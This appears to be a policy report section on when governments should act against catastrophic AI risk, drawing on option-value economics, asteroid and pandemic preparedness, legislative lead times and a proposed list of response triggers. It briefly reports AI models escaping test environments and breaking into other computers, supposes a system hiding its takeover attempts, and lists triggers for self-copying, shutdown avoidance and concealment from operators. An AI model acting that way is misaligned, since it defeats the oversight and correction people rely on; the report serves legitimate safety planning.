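LEAP's estimate of 0.35% for the 2027–2031 plan is so close to the strict limit's break-even point of 0.41% that a minister could reasonably wait for better evidence. Waiting is safe only if the warning time (how long before a catastrophe clear evidence of it appears) is longer than the lead time (how long a law takes to work). If the evidence appears three years ahead and the law takes two years to work, the government can wait for it. If the law takes five years, the government would have to start two years before the evidence appears.

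### What waiting is worth

Economists worked out the value of waiting by studying decisions about land. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and a separate paper by Claude Henry the same year showed that ordinary cost-benefit analysis gives wrong answers when a choice is irreversible and better information will come later. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains the idea with a forest that a government could preserve or clear for farmland. Nobody yet knows how valuable the forest's species are. Because clearing is irreversible, the government keeps both options open only by preserving the forest for now.

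The same reasoning applies to an expensive measure against AI risk. Suppose the measure costs $100 billion, which nobody can recover. There is a 20% chance that AI is dangerous, in which case the measure prevents $1 trillion of harm. Acting now has an expected net benefit of

0.2 × $1,000 billion − $100 billion = $100 billion

Now suppose that research will reveal within two years whether AI is dangerous, and that no harm will happen before then. A government that waits pays only if the danger is real, so it can expect

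0.2 × ($1,000 billion − $100 billion) = $180 billion

Waiting is worth $80 billion more, because it avoids an 80% chance of wasting $100 billion.

The answer changes if some of the harm becomes irreversible before a late measure can take effect. Let h be that share of the harm, q the probability that AI is dangerous, B the harm that an early measure prevents and C its cost. As long as a late measure would still be worth its cost, acting now is better when

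q × h × B > (1 − q) × C

The left side is the expected harm that a late measure would fail to prevent, and the right side is the expected waste of money from an early one. In the example, the two are equal when h is 40%. If h is 70%, waiting is worth $40 billion and acting now is worth $100 billion. If warning time exceeds lead time, h is zero.

In *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, Fisher (1997) stresses that postponing a decision has value only because the decision maker learns something by waiting. An unreliable warning therefore makes waiting less attractive. In the example, if there is only an even chance that the evidence appears in time, waiting is worth $90 billion even when h is zero, so acting now is slightly better.

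Climate economists face the same conflict between irreversible costs and irreversible harm. According to *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026), waiting can be best when scientists learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, while slow learning and a risk of sudden change favour early action. AI systems are changing fast, and the forecasters who debated their dangers for months in 2022 and 2023 hardly changed their views, which suggests AI is closer to the second case. But both sides can appeal to Arrow and Fisher. A company cannot take back a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, after publishing them, and a country that drives its AI companies abroad may lose them permanently.

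### Asteroids

An asteroid a kilometre across hits the Earth about once in 500,000 years, so the annual hazard is over 300 times lower than the LEAP experts' figure for AI. The United States has still worked on the problem for three decades. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA's Asteroid-Hunting Telescope on Track for 2027 Launch* (2025) recounts that a House committee led legislation in 1995 telling NASA to find 90% of near-Earth objects at least a kilometre across within ten years, and NASA did. In 2005 Congress asked NASA to find 90% of those at least 140 metres across within 15 years, but after 20 years it had found 44%.

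A new space telescope should reach the 90% goal 10 to 12 years after it starts work. It will launch no earlier than September 2027, according to NASA's *NEO Surveyor* page. A task that Congress expected to take 15 years will then have taken more than 30, even with support from both parties. NASA has also tested a defence before anyone needed one, by crashing its DART spacecraft into a small asteroid in 2022, which changed the asteroid's orbit.

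On December 27, 2024, a telescope in Chile spotted 2024 YR4, an asteroid about 60 metres across. The first calculations gave it about a 0.05% chance of hitting the Earth on December 22, 2032. By late January the estimate had passed 1%, the level at which the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) had agreed in advance to alert governments. IAWN's *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025) put the chance at 1.3%. *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4* (Borzych, 2025) reports that astronomers then published more than 500 observations from at least 63 telescopes and other facilities.

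The estimated probability that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit the Earth peaked at 3.1% on February 18 and fell to 0.004% five days later, according to IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025). Such a rise and fall is normal because, as astronomers narrow down an asteroid's path, the Earth takes up a growing share of the region where the asteroid could pass, until they rule out an impact.

About 99 in 100 alerts issued at a 1% chance of impact should prove false, so this one was not a mistake. It also required little action, since at 1% governments were committed only to sharing information, not to launching a spacecraft. The decision would have been harder if the probability had stayed at 3%. After April 2025 the asteroid would be too faint to see from the Earth until 2028, less than five years before the possible impact. DART took about five years from preliminary design to collision, so space agencies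 might have had to start building a spacecraft before they knew whether they needed it.

### Pandemics

Pandemics are far more common than asteroid impacts, and they give much less warning. There were four influenza pandemics between 1918 and 2009, so a planner in 2019 could have put the chance of another pandemic, mild or severe, within five years at about 18%. British officials had ranked pandemic influenza among the country's gravest risks since their first public register in 2008. In 2016 they rehearsed an influenza pandemic in an exercise called Cygnus and concluded that the country was not sufficiently prepared for a severe one. The United States had used up much of its stock of protective masks in 2009 and never fully replaced them.

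The World Health Organization learned of the outbreak in Wuhan on December 31, 2019, and Britain went into lockdown 12 weeks later. Britain approved its first vaccine on December 2, 2020, less than 11 months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. This unusually fast development was possible only because researchers had spent years on the underlying technology, and it still took nearly four times as long as the 12 weeks of warning before lockdown.

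Britain had also prepared for the wrong disease, influenza. Its 2017 risk register suggested that any other new infectious disease might kill up to 100 people, but Covid-19 killed more than 200,000 there. Antiviral drugs for influenza did not work against Covid-19, but a large capacity for testing and contact tracing would have helped against either disease. A department unsure which AI danger will come first has the same reason to prefer preparations that work against several.

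### Why people prepare too late

British and American officials knew the base rate for pandemics and still did too little. Howard Kunreuther, an economist who studied disaster insurance for decades, found the same pattern among homeowners. Many buy flood insurance only after a flood and cancel it after a few dry years, although their risk has not changed. He and two colleagues reported in 2012 that a typical new flood policy in the United States lasted only two to four years. Kunreuther argued that people treat a probability below some threshold as zero and regard a policy that never pays out as a waste of money.

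A 2004 experiment by Ralph Hertwig and colleagues helps explain this. People chose between losing 3 points for certain and taking a 10% chance of losing 32. When the researchers described the odds, 64% chose the certain loss, which is like buying insurance. Only 28% chose it when they had to learn the odds by drawing samples. They typically drew about seven times from each option, and a 10% event has a 48% chance of not appearing in seven draws, so many of them never saw the large loss.

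A minister who has never lived through a catastrophe is in the same position. The reaction after a disaster can be just as badly judged. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) reports that the terrorism insurance market froze after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and that insurers returned only once the federal government agreed to share the losses. The experiment also suggests that people who worry about AI may be giving catastrophe too much weight, because people tend to overweight rare events they have read about, and everyone knows about AI catastrophes only from descriptions.

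### How much warning AI would give

Some officials expect that a smaller AI disaster would give them time to act. The LEAP experts put the chance of an AI event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050 at 62%. For the same event, the Forecasting Research Institute reports medians of 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public.

Even under these forecasts, a catastrophe may happen without a smaller disaster first. If smaller disasters happen about once in 25 years, as the experts' forecast implies, and independently of catastrophes, about two-thirds of catastrophes before 2050 would have no smaller disaster before them. For catastrophes during the department's five-year plan, the share would be about nine in ten.

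The true shares are probably lower, because rapid progress in AI would make both kinds of event more likely. But a system trying to take control would have good reason to avoid a small failed attempt that might alert people, so test results and minor incidents may be the only warning.

Governments have ignored many minor incidents. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* (2026) lists several, including a hacking campaign in which a Chinese state group used AI to do 80–90% of the work. Congress responded with a hearing that also covered quantum and cloud computing. Attackers who used AI to steal hundreds of millions of records from Mexican government agencies drew even less reaction. After AI models escaped their test environments and broke into other organisations' computers in 2026, members of Congress and 15 state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI demanding answers. The article suggests that these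 incidents got attention partly because the companies themselves announced them and said they mattered.

A larger disaster might not slow development either. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models an AI race in which a catastrophe would harm the leader and the follower equally, so a warning that makes the catastrophe look worse does not change the advantage of being first. If each competitor believes its own system is safer than its rival's, the warning can even speed up the race. The result depends on the winner taking nearly everything, and it changes if governments respond by making developers liable for harm.

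Within five months of the Chernobyl accident in April 1986, governments agreed on two treaties about nuclear accidents, largely because the International Atomic Energy Agency already had the experts and the authority to bring governments together. No comparable agency exists for AI.

### How quickly governments have acted

American AI policy changed in June 2026 without a disaster. *New AI Executive Order* (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, 2026) links the change to reports that new models could find and exploit security flaws on a large scale. According to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, the administration had considered requiring licences for the most powerful models but chose a lighter approach after a delay of nearly two weeks. The order that President Trump signed on June 2 told agencies to design a voluntary scheme in which developers would give the government access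 to models before release.

On June 12 the government used export controls to stop foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Brennan Center (2026) called the ban on Fable 5 chaotic. Two days before the ban, LEAP closed a survey in which the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict an AI system's initial release on safety grounds by 2030. The ban does not count as such a restriction, because the models were already public, but it shows that a government with suitable legal powers can act within days.

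New laws and international agreements take much longer. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligent AI in September 2026, and it has not become law. That month, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the British prime minister wanted to use the country's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to broker a global agreement. Britain will seek that agreement before introducing its own dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) warns that the plan needs the support of both the United States and China.

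| Measure | Start | Result | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| US export-control directive | June 2026 | Restricted two models | Days |
| US scheme for access before release | Order of June 2, 2026 | Reportedly final in early August, but unpublished | Two months |
| EU powers over the most capable models | Proposal of April 2021 | In force from August 2026 | More than five years |
| US ban on superintelligence | Bill of September 2026 | Not law | Unknown |
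| British plan for a G20 agreement | Public by September 2026 | Talks during 2027 | More than a year, if it succeeds |

(The date for the US scheme comes from Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026).)

If Lifland and colleagues are right that AI will probably surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027, only the first two measures in the table are fast enough. If that is decades away, all of them could be fast enough.

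Any agreement to pause AI development would also need a quick response to cheating. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two countries, one six months behind the other. The lagging country would need 12 months of secret work to catch up at the start of the pause, but less than six after two years, because both countries keep adding computing power. In this example, the pause stops being worth the cost of monitoring after about 19 months, or almost 32 months if that cost is halved. The inputs are illustrative, but the result is a good reason to develop inspection methods before anyone negotiates a pause.

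### The case against acting early

Early rules can address the wrong danger, as Britain's pandemic plans did. The EU's AI Act, for example, singles out models partly by the computing power used to train them, but a trained model can also become more capable by working longer on each problem. Rules can also delay useful products, including life-saving medicines.

Companies and agencies that benefit from a rule will defend it even after it is no longer needed. ICLE's *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026) warns that even a voluntary review could favour established companies and give future administrations too much power over developers. The warning was reasonable, since within weeks the government was influencing the release of two leading models, as Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) describes.

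These objections are strong against expensive or permanent restrictions but much weaker against preparation. The department can write emergency plans, train inspectors and draft legislation for a tiny fraction of the cost of a strict limit. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) recommends plans for loss of control and other emergencies, and warns that some safeguards take years to set up and would come too late if work began only after dangerous capabilities arrived. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about companies deciding whether to adopt AI. A small trial leaves the larger decision open and teaches a company something about using the technology that it would not learn by only waiting.

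### A list of triggers

The department can prepare now and agree in advance on triggers, which are events that will set off particular costly measures. Carpenter and colleagues give an example for biological weapons, in which a government monitors requests to AI models for dangerous information. If a request looks suspicious, security agencies search known laboratories for the materials involved and consider warning the public transport systems at risk.

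The list below is a proposal for the 2027–2031 plan. The numbers are judgements, and ministers should settle them before any trigger is close.

| Trigger | Response | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Tests show that a model helps untrained people get much further towards making a dangerous pathogen | Block its release and the publication of its weights until its safeguards pass independent tests | 7 days |
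| METR or government testers find that an AI system can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | Order the developer to isolate it and admit inspectors | 48 hours |
| An outside assessment finds AI progress at a leading company running at three times its earlier rate | Brief the cabinet, review this list monthly and propose a joint slowdown to other governments | 30 days |
| An AI system conceals its actions from its operators, or they cannot reverse what it has done | Cut off its computing power and alert other governments | 24 hours |
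| An AI-driven event kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage | Suspend the systems involved and open an inquiry | 24 hours |
| LEAP and AIRO both put the chance of a catastrophe over the next five years above 0.41% | Ask the legislature to vote on the strict limit | 60 days |
| No trigger occurs by the end of 2031 | Let the emergency powers expire unless the legislature renews them | End of plan |

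Most of these triggers concern what AI systems can do, because waiting for deaths would leave too little warning time. The third trigger may be close to being met, since METR would not have been surprised if Anthropic had already reached three times its earlier rate. Concealment and irreversibility are on the list because the Institute for Security and Technology's *An AI Loss of Control "Warning Shot"* treats them as the point where people may no longer be able to correct a problem. The forecast trigger requires both sources to pass 0.41% because AIRO's figure is already above that, at 0.75%. The expiry date partly answers the objection about entrenched rules.

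A trigger works only if the government learns that it has occurred. The most capable systems may run inside a company for months before release, so the department needs a legal right to test them there. It also needs to have the emergency powers in the table before a trigger occurs, since passing a law afterwards would add months or years to the lead time. Ministers may still be tempted to raise a threshold as soon as AI reaches it. The department can make this harder by publishing the list and requiring a minister who overrides a trigger to explain the decision to the legislature within a week.
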